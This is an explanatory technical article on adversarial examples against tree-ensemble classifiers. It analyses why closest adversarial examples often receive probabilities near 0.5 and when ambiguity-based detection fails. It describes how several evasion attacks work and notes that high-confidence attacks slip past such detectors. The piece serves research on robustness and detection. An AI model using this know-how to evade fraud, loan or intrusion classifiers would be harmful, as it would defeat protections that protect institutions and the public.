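# Do adversarial examples lie near decision boundaries? Ensemble probabilities near 0.5 and the limits of ambiguity-based detection

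## Decision boundaries, predicted probabilities and the ambiguity score

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues give the example of a bank's loan-approval model, whose decision could change if an applicant's record showed one extra month of work seniority. An attacker who wants the smallest possible change will stop as soon as the decision flips, which leaves the altered record just past the point where the model switches answers. Many models also output a probability, and one might expect it to be close to 0.5 there.

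This suggests a detector that needs almost no extra computation. The model already computes the probability, so the bank could hold back any application that comes out near 0.5. Its success would depend on whether an input altered just enough to change the model's answer also gets a probability near 0.5, a question that has several parts.

### Small changes that flip a prediction

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. With two classes, one is conventionally called "positive", and the model outputs a predicted probability p for it. The prediction is positive when p is above 0.5 and negative when p is below. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the classifier switches from one class to another, so with two classes it lies where p crosses 0.5. Confidence is the probability the model gives to the class it predicts, which with two classes is 0.5 + |p − 0.5|.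 The predicted probability is not a measured frequency of being right, and a model can assign 0.99 to the wrong class.

In *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Meert and Davis (2022) define an altered input x̃ as an adversarial example of an original x when the distance between them is small, the model classifies x correctly, and the model predicts a different class for x̃. The definition does not depend on confidence, so x̃ counts whether the model gives the wrong class a probability of 0.51 or 0.999.

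The definition also assumes that a small change leaves the true class the same, which can be false. In *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models*, Chandra, Gupta and colleagues (2025) give the example of university admission with a cut-off grade, where two applicants with almost equal grades should get different answers. They also checked how often something similar might happen in a published tree model. A verification tool searched near 2,200 test inputs and found 258 places where a small change altered the prediction. In 35 of these, the nearby training data contained both classes, so a change was to be expected. In 137, the nearby training data all had one class, and in the remaining 86 there was too little nearby data to tell. Of the 172 cases with enough data to judge, most look like errors, but about a fifth do not.

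Calling a perturbation "small" requires a way to measure distance, called a norm. The tree-ensemble work here uses the l∞ norm (read "l-infinity"), which is the largest change made to any single feature. The features need a common scale for this to make sense, so Devos and colleagues first rescale each one to run from 0 at its lowest value to 1 at its highest. Suppose incomes in the bank's data range from 20,000 to 120,000 and seniority from 0 to 40 years. Raising an income by 1,000 is then a change of 0.01, and adding one month of seniority is a change of about 0.002. Doing both gives an l∞ distance of 0.01, because only the larger change counts. Likewise, changing one pixel of an image by 0.01 and changing every pixel by 0.01 are equally large perturbations.

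### How tree ensembles arrive at a probability

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing one feature with a threshold. Each path through the tests ends at a leaf that holds a number. A tree ensemble combines many such trees, and the two common ways of combining them produce rather different probabilities.

*Introduction to Boosted Trees*, the tutorial for the XGBoost boosting library, describes a boosted ensemble's final score as the sum of the leaf values from the individual trees. That sum, z, can be any number, so the model passes it through the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), to get a probability between 0 and 1. A sum of zero gives a probability of exactly 0.5.

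Three invented trees show what this does to the bank's applicants, with both features on the 0–1 scale and "approve" as the positive class:

- Tree 1 adds −1.2 if income is below 0.4, and +1.0 otherwise.
- Tree 2 adds −0.6 if seniority is below 0.5, and +0.9 otherwise.
- Tree 3 adds −0.3 if income is below 0.7, and +1.1 otherwise.

| | Income below 0.4 | Income 0.4 to 0.7 | Income 0.7 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
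| Seniority below 0.5 | z = −2.1, p = 0.11 | z = 0.1, p = 0.52 | z = 1.5, p = 0.82 |
| Seniority 0.5 or more | z = −0.6, p = 0.35 | z = 1.6, p = 0.83 | z = 3.0, p = 0.95 |

Every applicant falls into one of six boxes, and everyone in a box gets the same probability. Raising an applicant's income from 0.41 to 0.69 doesn't change the probability, but raising it from 0.399 to 0.4 changes it a lot. The decision boundary is the line where income equals 0.4. There, p jumps across 0.5 without ever equaling 0.5, which affects what the closest adversarial example looks like.

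*Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Perini and colleagues) calls the list of leaves that an input reaches, one per tree, its output configuration. Each possible configuration corresponds to exactly one box. Three trees with two leaves each would give eight combinations, but two of them are impossible because they would need an income both below 0.4 and above 0.7, which leaves the six in the table. Real ensembles have far more. An XGBoost model trained on Californian house prices, with only eight trees, each at most five tests deep, had 385,214 possible configurations, while the whole data set had roughly 20,600 examples. Nearly all of the model's boxes therefore contain no training examples, although it still gives an output for them.

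The jumps can also go back and forth. Chandra and colleagues trained an XGBoost model to predict whether a breast mass is malignant, then increased one feature, the average number of concave points in the cell outlines, while holding the others fixed. Within a tiny range, the predicted likelihood of malignancy dropped sharply and then rose again, which three oncologists independently confirmed as an anomaly. So a tree ensemble's boundary need not be a single surface with one class on either side. Chandra and colleagues also note that feed-forward neural networks do not have these discontinuities. Their output can change steeply, but it passes through the values in between.

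Scikit-learn's *Ensembles*, the user guide to a standard Python library, defines a random forest's probability as the mean of its trees' probabilities. Each tree's probability is the share of positive training examples in the leaf that the input reaches. In the original random forest, each tree instead votes for a class. The two methods can give different predictions. If three trees output 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, the vote is two to one for the positive class, but the average is 0.43, so averaging predicts the negative class.

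Adding tree outputs also produces extreme values of p more easily than averaging them. If a hundred boosted trees each add 0.05, the sum is 5 and p is 0.993, whereas if a hundred forest trees each output 0.55, p is 0.55. A boosted ensemble can reach near-certainty by adding many small contributions, but a forest gets close to 0 or 1 only if nearly all of its trees do. A threshold on p chosen for one kind of ensemble may therefore not suit the other.

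### The ambiguity score

To use closeness to 0.5 as a detector, one needs a number that is high in the middle and low at both ends. Devos and colleagues use

ambiguity(x) = 1 − |2p − 1|.

The ambiguity score equals 1 when the predicted probability p is 0.5 and 0 when p is 0 or 1. It is symmetric around 0.5, so p = 0.1 and p = 0.9 get the same score. For a boosted ensemble, one can also compute it from the sum of the leaf values.

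| Predicted probability p | Sum z in a boosted ensemble | Confidence | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Ambiguity equals 2 × (1 − confidence). Because this relation is linear, a mean ambiguity converts directly to a mean confidence. On phoneme, a small data set with five features, Devos and colleagues report a mean ambiguity of 0.68 for adversarial examples at the smallest possible distance and 0.017 for normal inputs, which correspond to mean confidences of 0.66 and about 0.99. A mean of 0.66 is considerably further from 0.5 than the phrase "on the boundary" might suggest, but it is still far below the mean for normal inputs.

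With more than two classes, the decision boundary need not be at a probability of 0.5, because the model can switch between two classes that each have a probability of 0.3. The natural alternative is to measure the gap between the two largest probabilities. *ADDMU* (2022), a paper on detecting adversarial examples with uncertainty estimates, defines examples near the boundary as those with a small gap. With two classes, the gap is |p − (1 − p)| = |2p − 1|, so ambiguity is one minus the gap and the two definitions agree.

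Two inputs can have the same maximum softmax probability but different gaps. The maximum softmax probability is the largest class probability that a neural network outputs, and it is the usual measure of the network's confidence. For example, an input with class probabilities 0.45, 0.44 and 0.11 has the same maximum as one with 0.45, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.10. But the first input has a gap of 0.01 and is close to switching class, while the second has a gap of 0.30.

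### Scoring a detector

A detector scores each input without knowing its true class and flags it as adversarial if the score is above some threshold. Flagged inputs get no prediction. The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that the detector flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of normal inputs that it flags by mistake. Coverage is the share of normal inputs that still receive a prediction, or one minus the false alarm rate. Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate but reduces coverage.

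Researchers use the AUC (area under the ROC curve) to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen adversarial input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, with ties counting as half. Suppose three normal inputs have ambiguities of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.70, and two adversarial ones have 0.68 and 0.90. The adversarial input scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A threshold of 0.5 would flag both adversarial inputs and one of the three normal ones, giving a detection rate of 100%, a false alarm rate of 33% and coverage of 67%.

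Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means that adversarial inputs tend to have lower ambiguity scores than normal ones. If the two adversarial inputs above had ambiguities of 0.01, both would rank below every normal input and the AUC would be 0. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so ranking inputs by ambiguity always gives the same AUC as ranking them by low confidence.

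### Three claims that need separate evidence

People who say that adversarial examples lie near the decision boundary may mean any of three things.

One is a claim about distance: a short step in input space takes the adversarial example back across the boundary. This is true almost by definition. The original and altered inputs get different predictions, so the prediction must change somewhere on the straight line between them, at a point no further from the altered input than the original is. Researchers disagree about why ordinary inputs have a boundary so close to them. *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection* (2018) lists several proposals for neural networks. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are scattered densely but thinly through the input space, somewhat as the rational numbers are among the reals. Goodfellow and colleagues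 attributed them to the linear response of network layers to their inputs, and Tanay and Griffin to boundaries that tilt strongly relative to the line between the class averages.

Another claim is that the model gives adversarial examples a probability p near 0.5. This does not follow from the claim about distance, because it also depends on how much p changes over the short step. In the bank example, an applicant whose income moves from just under 0.4 to exactly 0.4 ends up with a p of 0.52 if seniority is low and 0.83 if it is high. The attacker's aim matters too. Cascioli and colleagues describe one attack that minimises the distance to the original and another that accepts any distance up to a limit and pushes the model's output as far as it can towards the wrong class. In the paper with Perini, Devos and colleagues distinguish low-confidence attacks, which end near 0.5, from high-confidence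 ones. Some definitions of an adversarial example rule the claim out. The 2018 paper on uncertainty measures gives as the most common definition an input close to a real one that the network classifies wrongly "with high score", so a wrong answer at 0.51 would hardly count as adversarial.

Nothing in a tree ensemble moves p towards 0.5 when an input is unfamiliar. The outermost boxes extend indefinitely, so the three-tree model would give 0.95 to a senior applicant with ten times the highest income in the data. Neural networks have a similar weakness. The 2018 paper describes synthetic inputs that are far from all training data by any reasonable measure and still get confident predictions. So even if adversarial examples differ somehow from the training data, that is not a reason to expect probabilities near 0.5, whether or not they lie near a decision boundary.

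A detector relies on the converse claim, that an input with p near 0.5 is probably adversarial. This could be false even if every adversarial example had a p of exactly 0.5, because normal borderline inputs also get probabilities near 0.5. How often it holds depends on how many normal inputs get such probabilities and on how rare attacks are. *ADDMU* found that existing detectors for adversarial examples mostly caught attacks with a small gap between the two largest probabilities, while attacks with a large gap often passed as natural inputs. The paper concludes that these detectors were identifying inputs near the boundary rather than adversarial ones.

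## Why the closest adversarial example lies at the boundary

Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, write the attacker's problem as

minimise d(x, x̃) subject to c(x̃) ≠ c(x).

With x and x̃ as before, d is a distance and c gives the model's predicted class. Probability does not appear in the problem, so a p near 0.5 in the solution is a by-product of minimizing the distance. For a model whose score varies continuously, p is exactly 0.5. For a tree ensemble, p can land some way past 0.5, by an amount that depends on the size of the last step in the model's output.

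### When the score is continuous

Suppose the bank used a model based only on income, with z = 40 × (income − 0.4) and p = σ(z) as before. An applicant with an income of 0.375 gets z = −1 and p = 0.27, and the bank correctly turns them down. As income rises, z increases and reaches zero at 0.4. The smallest change that could win approval is therefore 0.025, which brings p to 0.5.

The same holds for any continuous score. Let r be the distance from x to the closest adversarial example x̃. The model classifies every point nearer than r correctly, because a mistake there would be a closer adversarial example. The score is therefore on the correct side of zero at every point between x and x̃, but not at x̃ itself. Because the score is continuous, it must be exactly zero at x̃, which means p = 0.5. (If the model counts a tie as the correct class, there is strictly no closest adversarial example,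 only a series of mistakes whose distances approach r and whose p approaches 0.5.) With more than two classes, the two competing classes are equally probable at x̃ by the same reasoning, though that probability need not be 0.5.

Real attacks stop slightly past r, and the effect on p depends on how steeply the score changes. If the score changes by 50 per unit of distance, stopping 0.001 past r puts the score 0.05 past zero, and the confidence in the wrong class is 0.51. If it changes by 1,000 per unit, stopping at the same point puts the score 1 past zero, and the confidence is 0.73.

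The argument also needs a distance that shrinks when x̃ moves back towards x. The l∞ norm does this, as do the l1 and l2 norms, which add up the changes to all features (l2 after squaring them). The L0 distance does not, because it counts how many features have changed, however large the changes are. Moving a feature halfway back does not reduce that count, so an attacker who minimises it can finish anywhere beyond the boundary. Kantchelian and colleagues' fast approximate attack for this distance repeatedly makes the single-feature change that moves the score furthest towards the wrong class, until the prediction flips. It therefore makes the largest available change to the score on its final step, even if a much smaller one would have been enough.

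The argument also doesn't apply to an attacker who isn't minimising distance. If the applicant above can raise their income by up to 0.075 and wants the most secure approval, they will raise it to 0.45, where p is 0.88.

### When the score moves in steps

A tree ensemble divides the input space into boxes and gives the same score everywhere inside a box, so the closest adversarial example is the nearest point of some wrongly classified box. Kantchelian and colleagues show that each of this point's features either keeps its original value or sits at one of the ensemble's thresholds. The boxes include one edge and exclude the other, so an attacker sometimes has to move a feature just past a threshold, and their implementation adds 0.0001 for this. Apart from that small allowance, the closest adversarial example is exactly at the boundary, as it is for a continuous score.

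The ensemble's probability for x̃ need not be near 0.5. The score doesn't approach zero as x̃ nears the edge of its box, and the attacker's constraint requires only that the sum of the leaf values have the wrong sign. Sums of −0.05 and −3 both satisfy it.

A single decision tree is the extreme case. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) gives a method for finding its closest adversarial example exactly, by computing the box of inputs that reach each leaf. If the nearest leaf of the wrong class holds only training examples of that class, a tree that reports class shares will output p = 0 or p = 1 there, so the adversarial example has an ambiguity of 0 even though it lies on the boundary.

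Devos and colleagues (2022) attribute the ambiguity score's success on closest adversarial examples to their position just across the decision boundary, where the model is uncertain "by definition". That is right for a continuous score but too strong for trees, as the mean ambiguity of 0.68 on phoneme shows. That mean is still far from 0, so something must usually keep a tree ensemble's raw score from going far past zero.

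### A bound on the overshoot

Suppose the model correctly puts an original x in the positive class, so its score z starts above zero. (The signs are reversed for a negative original.) Let x̃ be a closest adversarial example in the l∞ norm, at distance r. At least one feature has therefore moved by the full r, while others may have moved less.

1. Pull every feature that has moved by the full r slightly back, just enough to return it to the near side of any threshold it has only just crossed. Leave the other features alone, and call the result y.
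2. The largest change is now smaller than r, so y is nearer to x than the closest adversarial example. The model must classify it correctly, and z(y) is above zero.
3. The only splits that separate y from x̃ are the ones crossed last. Let D be the total drop in leaf values across them, added up over all the trees that they affect. Then z(x̃) = z(y) − D.
4. Since z(y) is above zero, z(x̃) is above −D.

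The score therefore overshoots zero by less than D, and the confidence in the wrong class is below σ(D).

| Total drop D at the last crossing | Upper limit on confidence in the wrong class | Lower limit on ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.24 |
| 4.1 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

Suppose a boosted ensemble gives x a score of +3.0, or p = 0.95. The closest adversarial example crosses one threshold shared by two trees, whose leaf values change by −2.1 and −2.0. The new score is 3.0 − 4.1 = −1.1, so p is 0.25, the confidence in the wrong class is 0.75 and the ambiguity is 0.50. The bound permits a confidence of up to 0.98, but 3.0 of the 4.1 drop only brought the score down to zero. A detector with an ambiguity threshold of 0.6 would miss this input, even though no adversarial example is closer to x.

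In another ensemble, the last crossing might take the score from +0.10 to −0.05. Then p is 0.49 and the ambiguity is 0.98, almost as high as for a continuous score.

For a random forest, the bound applies to p directly. Each tree's probability is between 0 and 1, so in a forest of 100 trees, changing one tree's output moves the average by at most 0.01. If the last crossing affects only one tree, p is at least 0.49, but if it affects 20, p could be as low as 0.30.

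The bound also covers ties, which are common in the l∞ norm because an attacker who has to move one feature by r can move all the others by up to r without increasing the distance. In the three-tree model of the bank, take an applicant with an income of 0.35 and seniority of 0.47, whom the bank correctly rejects with a score of −2.1. The smallest change that leads to approval raises income from 0.35 to 0.4, which gives a p of 0.52. Raising seniority by 0.03 as well keeps the l∞ distance at 0.05 but moves the applicant to a box where p is 0.83. Both are closest adversarial examples. Crossing the income threshold changes tree 1's output by 2.2, so no tied example can have a p above σ(2.2) = 0.90, but the distance alone does not determine which of them an attack will return.

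The l1 and l2 norms limit the overshoot more tightly, since every change adds to the distance. Pulling back any single changed feature brings x̃ closer to x and restores the correct prediction. The overshoot must therefore be smaller than the smallest of the drops at the changed features' last thresholds.

### Learning rate, number of trees and shared thresholds

D can be large because individual trees change a lot or because many trees change at once.

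A boosted ensemble scales down each new tree's leaf values by a factor called the learning rate before adding the tree to the rest. Kantchelian and colleagues trained 1,000 trees at a learning rate of 0.02 to tell handwritten 2s from 6s. Devos, Perini and colleagues used 50 trees at a learning rate of 0.9 for ijcnn1, a data set with 22 features. Suppose crossing a threshold changes one tree's leaf value by 4 before scaling. At a rate of 0.02, the score moves by 0.08, and if a closest adversarial example crosses this threshold last, its confidence is at most 0.52. At a rate of 0.9, the score moves by 3.6, and the limit is 0.97.

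Adding trees directly shrinks the steps only in a forest, where each tree then has a smaller share of the average. In a boosted ensemble, later trees do not shrink the steps of earlier ones, although people who train many trees usually also choose a low learning rate, which makes each step smaller.

Shared thresholds can undo the benefit of small steps. If 45 of the trees with a step of 0.08 test the same feature at the same value, crossing that value moves the score by 3.6 again. This may well happen at low learning rates, because each tree corrects only a little of the remaining error, so the next tree is fitted to nearly the same error and can end up with the same split. Shared thresholds are more likely with images, because pixels take a limited number of values. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) has to adapt its attack to duplicate thresholds,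 because the attack otherwise changes one tree at a time, and crossing a shared threshold changes several at once.

Sharing a threshold does not always make p more extreme. In the example that starts at +3.0, separating the two thresholds would change nothing, because the score stays positive after either drop alone and the attacker needs both. If the score started at +1.9, crossing the shared threshold would take it to −2.2, where p is 0.10. With separate thresholds, the attacker could stop after crossing one, at −0.2 or −0.1, where p is 0.45 or 0.48.

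Some ensembles are designed to avoid sharing. In *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2024) train "large-spread" ensembles, in which different trees' thresholds on the same feature differ by more than twice the attacker's maximum change. Changing one feature within that maximum can therefore affect the outcome of at most one tree. If a single feature has moved by the full r, D comes from a single tree. That tree's step could still be large, so a large-spread ensemble does not guarantee a p near 0.5.

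Calzavara and colleagues define adversarial gain as the change in a tree's leaf value in the attacker's favour. In their example, an input can reach a leaf with a gain of 0.6 by moving one feature by 5, or a leaf with a gain of 0.1 by moving another feature by 1. An attacker minimising distance chooses the smaller gain if it is enough to flip the ensemble's prediction. The overshoot tends to be small when many small gains are available for small changes to the input.

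Attackers may often find larger steps. Cascioli and colleagues hypothesise that parts of a tree ensemble are unusually sensitive, so that crossing a threshold there changes the output a lot. They generated 10,000 closest adversarial examples on each of two data sets, handwritten digits and web spam, and found that fewer than 10% of the features changed in more than 5% of the examples. This fits the hypothesis, but counting which features change does not measure how far the score moves. Those features could also change often because many of their thresholds lie near ordinary inputs.

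### What different attacks optimise

Devos and colleagues distinguish low-confidence from high-confidence attacks, and white-box attacks, which use the model's internal structure, from black-box attacks, which use only its predictions. An attack's access to the model does not determine its confidence, which depends mostly on what the attack optimises and when it stops.

Kantchelian and colleagues find the exact minimum distance by solving a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. An on/off variable represents each threshold test, other variables record which leaf is active in each tree, and constraints keep the tests and leaves consistent. Identical tests in different trees share a variable, so they switch together. The solver then finds the smallest distance at which the sum of the leaf values has the wrong sign. Its answer satisfies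 the overshoot bound, but can take a long time to compute. Kantchelian and colleagues prove that even deciding whether any input gets a score of a given sign is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, the exact programme took an average of 52 minutes per input on HIGGS, a large particle-physics data set.

A series of searches can also find the smallest distance. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) introduces Veritas, a tool that searches for the highest output an ensemble can reach within a given distance δ of an input. If even the highest output leaves the prediction unchanged, there is no adversarial example within δ, and the next search uses a larger δ. Otherwise, it uses a smaller one. In a test on handwritten digits with 10 such steps, Veritas proved that it had found the exact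 minimum in 99% of cases, partly because pixel values are whole numbers.

The two methods find the same distance but may return different inputs. The integer programme can return any of the tied solutions, whereas Veritas, if it runs its last search to the end, returns the one with the highest wrong output. For the bank applicant with two equally short routes to approval, Veritas would return the one with a p of 0.83.

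The LT-attack of Zhang and colleagues approximates the closest adversarial example to x. It starts from a random adversarial example, usually far from x. At each step, it checks leaf combinations that differ from the current one in a single tree, or in several trees that share a threshold, and moves to the one closest to x that the model still misclassifies. It stops when no such neighbour is closer to x than the current example. On ordinary boosted ensembles, its average l∞ distance matched the exact minimum on HIGGS but was 2.07 times the minimum on handwritten digits.

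Even at twice the minimum distance, the attack's result usually still satisfies a form of the overshoot bound. If one feature has changed more than all the others, moving it back across its last threshold gives a neighbour closer to x. Because the attack has stopped, the model must classify that neighbour correctly, and the rest of the derivation is unchanged. A p near 0.5 requires only that the attack stop just past some boundary, not necessarily the nearest one. Text attacks that stop at the first changed prediction also stop just past a boundary, although replacing a word can be a large step.

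Some distance-minimising attacks use only the predicted class, not its probability. Zhang and colleagues compared their attack with two such black-box methods, SignOPT and HSJA, which move along the decision boundary towards x. On handwritten digits, the adversarial examples these methods found were respectively 13.93 and 8.36 times as far from x as the closest one, because the methods get stuck on a tree ensemble's jagged boundary. Even so, their objective doesn't reward moving deep into the wrong class.

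Restricting the search can remove the link between distance and p. RBA-Appr, another attack in the same comparison, searches only boxes that contain training examples of the opposite class. It skips the empty boxes between the input and those boxes, where the prediction may already have flipped, and the model is likely to be confident in the boxes it does search. On handwritten digits, its average distance was about 70 times the exact minimum. So although RBA-Appr minimises distance within the boxes it searches, there is no reason to expect its results to have p near 0.5.

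Veritas can also directly maximise the wrong output within a distance δ that the attacker sets in advance. A larger δ never makes the result less extreme, since every input that was available before is still available. For the applicant with an income of 0.35 and seniority of 0.47, a δ just above 0.05 allows a p of 0.83, and one just above 0.35 allows 0.95. The overshoot bound still limits p when δ is barely above the smallest distance that flips the prediction, but it no longer applies once δ is large enough for the attacker to cross further thresholds after the flip.

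The Cube attack makes random changes to a few features at a time, moving them to the edge of the allowed distance. It keeps only the changes that move the prediction towards the wrong class. Cube runs for a fixed number of iterations, so it can keep increasing the model's confidence in the wrong class after the prediction has flipped. Devos and colleagues attribute its high-confidence results to this. In their measurements with Perini, Cube and Veritas produced examples with confident predictions, while LT-attack and exact minimisation produced examples with probabilities near 0.5.

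## Probabilities measured on adversarial examples in image and tabular tree ensembles

The overshoot bound limits a tree ensemble's confidence on a closest adversarial example, but in models with large steps the limit is close to 1. The actual confidence of such models therefore has to be measured. Three studies have measured it, all from overlapping teams centred on KU Leuven, so they are not fully independent. *Real-Time Evasion Detection in Tree Ensemble Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems*, by Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani at another university, builds on these studies' hypothesis that adversarial examples reach unusual combinations of leaves, rather than on their findings about probability.

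The measurements broadly support the idea that models have low confidence in their predictions on the closest adversarial examples. But on some data sets the average confidence in the wrong class is well above 0.5, and it can come close to 1 if the attacker may change the input by a few times the minimum needed to cause a misclassification.

### The 2022 experiments

In their preprint, Devos and colleagues used eight data sets with two classes each. Six are tabular, including phoneme, with 5 features and 5,400 examples, and covtype, with 54 features and 581,000 examples. The other two contain images of 784 pixels each. One has handwritten 2s and 4s from MNIST, and the other has pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST.

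On each data set they trained XGBoost models, random forests and GROOT forests. GROOT changes the rule for choosing each tree's splits to make the forest harder to attack, which lowers accuracy somewhat. On the clothing images, GROOT forests classified 71% of test inputs correctly, compared with 84% for ordinary random forests and 87% for XGBoost.

The researchers divided each data set into five parts, trained on four and attacked inputs from the fifth, repeating this with each part in turn. Each time, they picked 500 correctly classified inputs and used Veritas to generate three sets of adversarial examples in the l∞ norm. The first set contains the closest adversarial examples. For the second and third sets, Veritas could change each feature by up to two and five times the median distance in the first set, respectively.

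The limit is a multiple of the median minimum distance, not of each input's own. If the median is 0.02, the twofold limit is 0.04. An input whose closest adversarial example is 0.01 away can then be perturbed by up to four times its minimum distance, while one at 0.039 can barely exceed its minimum. An input at 0.05 has no adversarial example within the limit. The twofold set can therefore mix examples deep in the wrong class with others that have barely crossed the boundary. At five times the median, most inputs can be perturbed well beyond their minimum distance.

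### Individual images

The design allows for up to 180,000 adversarial examples (500 inputs, three sets, five rounds, three kinds of ensemble and eight data sets), but Devos and colleagues print individual probabilities for only 72 altered images, which they describe as illustrative. They show four originals from each image data set, two per class, with three adversarial versions of each original for each kind of ensemble.

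The closest adversarial examples among these images have predicted probabilities close to 0.5, which Devos and colleagues use to explain why the ambiguity score tends to detect them. But at five times the median distance, XGBoost predicts the wrong class with very high confidence. Fooling XGBoost also took smaller changes than fooling the other two kinds of ensemble. The altered pixels are hard to make out in the 4s and in all of the clothing images, so an image can look unchanged to a person while XGBoost gives the wrong class a probability close to 1.

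GROOT forests were harder to fool, and Veritas often returned the same image for the twofold and fivefold limits. Devos and colleagues attribute this to the smaller space of adversarial examples. Another, simpler reason for the digits is that the median distance for GROOT was 0.4 of the full pixel range, so the twofold limit covers most of the range and the fivefold limit exceeds it. Changes of that size are hardly small, and the resulting images may not qualify as adversarial examples.

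Four originals per data set show that both outcomes occur, but are too few to show how often. Some closest adversarial examples in the same experiments may well have had probabilities far from 0.5, especially since the XGBoost models for the images used learning rates of 0.7 and 0.9, which allow large steps.

### Average confidence on phoneme

For phoneme, Devos and colleagues report averages over whole sets. The confidences below follow from their mean ambiguities.

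| Phoneme inputs | Mean ambiguity | Mean confidence in the predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.017 | 0.99 |
| Closest adversarial examples | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Adversarial examples within five times the median distance | 0.008 | 0.996 |

When the attack is allowed to change inputs more, it makes the model more confident in its wrong answers than it usually is about normal inputs. On average, the model gives the true class of a fivefold example a probability of 0.4%, compared with about 0.85% for the class it rejects on a normal input.

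The low mean ambiguity of the fivefold set implies that at least 96% of its examples received a wrong answer with a confidence above 0.9. Any example with a confidence of 0.9 or less has an ambiguity of at least 0.2, so if more than 4% of the set were like that, the mean would be above 0.008.

The mean confidence for the closest examples is much less informative. It would be 0.66 if every example had a confidence of 0.66, but also if 70% had a confidence of 0.525 and the other 30% had 0.975. In the second case, "close to 0.5" would describe most of the examples well and the rest very badly. The mean guarantees only that at least 36% of the closest examples had a confidence below 0.75.

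A mean of 0.66 is well above the values near 0.5 in the images. One possible reason is that phoneme has only five features. An attacker who can alter 784 pixels has many more thresholds to choose from, and may more often find one that only just changes the prediction when crossed. Devos and colleagues do not test this explanation or state which of the three kinds of ensemble the phoneme averages come from.

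The mean confidence of 0.99 on normal phoneme inputs is oddly high, given that none of the three kinds of ensemble classified more than 88% of test inputs correctly on average. If the normal inputs included mistakes at the usual rate, the model's mean confidence on the 12% it got wrong would be about 0.93, even if its confidence on every correct prediction was 1. The model would then be much more confident in its ordinary mistakes than in those produced by a distance-minimising attack.

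Part of the contrast in ambiguity comes from the model's overconfidence on normal inputs. If its confidence matched its accuracy, its mean confidence on phoneme would be about 0.88, much closer to 0.66.

### Confidence under four attacks

The peer-reviewed version appeared at the machine-learning conference ECML PKDD in 2023, with Lorenzo Perini as an additional author. Devos and colleagues replaced phoneme and spambase, a small spam-detection data set, with electricity and Californian housing, which have eight features each. They turned the housing data into a two-class problem by predicting whether a price is above the median. The later study therefore has no averages for phoneme.

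They also changed some of the models. For the clothing images, XGBoost went from 50 trees at a learning rate of 0.9 to 100 trees at 0.1. The smaller steps should bring the probabilities of the closest adversarial examples nearer to 0.5. The random forests no longer had a depth limit, but each tree could have at most 255 leaves. Deeper trees tend to have purer leaves, which lets a forest give more extreme probabilities.

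The attacks changed most. Instead of one tool with three distance limits, the researchers used LT-attack, exact distance minimisation, Veritas with a fixed limit, and Cube. Each attack had to produce 500 adversarial examples in each of the five rounds. They found the exact minimum with Veritas's series of searches, which was about ten times faster than integer programming. This method can favour the most confident of several equally close examples, so the exact minimisers in both studies may show somewhat higher confidences than integer programming would have given.

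Devos and colleagues plot the distribution of XGBoost's confidence on normal inputs and on the adversarial examples from each attack, combining all eight data sets. Confidence is very high on normal inputs, low on examples from the two attacks that minimise distance, and high on those from Veritas and Cube.

LT-attack's low final confidences fit the argument that an attack can exceed the minimum distance and still produce a low-confidence prediction if it stops just past a boundary. Cube uses only the model's predictions, so an operator who keeps the model's trees secret can't count on attacks ending near 0.5.

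The plots are smoothed curves that pool models with learning rates from 0.1 to 0.9. They show a clear difference between the attacks, but not what share of the closest examples had a confidence below, say, 0.6. The pooled curve could easily obscure a data set like phoneme, where the closest examples had an average confidence of 0.66. The main paper has no such plots for random forests or GROOT, though the detection results for both fit the same split between the two kinds of attack.

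### Two searches compared

Cascioli and colleagues wanted to generate adversarial examples faster. Because their attacks tend to change the same features repeatedly, they tried searching only over those features, about a fifth of the total on average. To check whether this produced worse adversarial examples, they compare confidence in the wrong class after full and restricted searches from the same original example, in an appendix to the preprint version. They report only the average difference, not the confidences themselves.

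These are the differences for XGBoost, with each model's learning rate. The image tasks here are digits 0–4 against 5–9 and the corresponding split of the clothing classes.

| Data set | Learning rate | Difference when minimising distance | Difference when maximising the wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| higgs | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.094 |
| vehicle | 0.1 | 0.013 | 0.200 |
| miniboone | 0.1 | 0.014 | 0.135 |
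| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 0.018 | 0.319 |
| prostate | 0.5 | 0.026 | 0.231 |
| webspam | 0.5 | 0.047 | 0.273 |
| sensorless | 0.5 | 0.058 | 0.122 |
| covtype | 0.9 | 0.097 | 0.106 |
| MNIST | 0.5 | 0.109 | 0.172 |
| roadsafety | 0.5 | 0.129 | 0.178 |

When the attack minimises distance, the four models with a learning rate of 0.1 have the four smallest differences, averaging 0.014 compared with 0.078 for the other six. This is consistent with both searches stopping just past a boundary, because small steps then leave both results close to 0.5. When the attack maximises the wrong output, the learning rate has no visible effect (the averages are 0.19 and 0.18).

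This pattern comes from ten data sets that differ in many other ways, and Cascioli and colleagues did not set out to test it. A small difference could also arise if both searches ended equally far from 0.5. Still, all ten models had 50 trees of similar depth, so the number and depth of the trees are not obvious alternative explanations.

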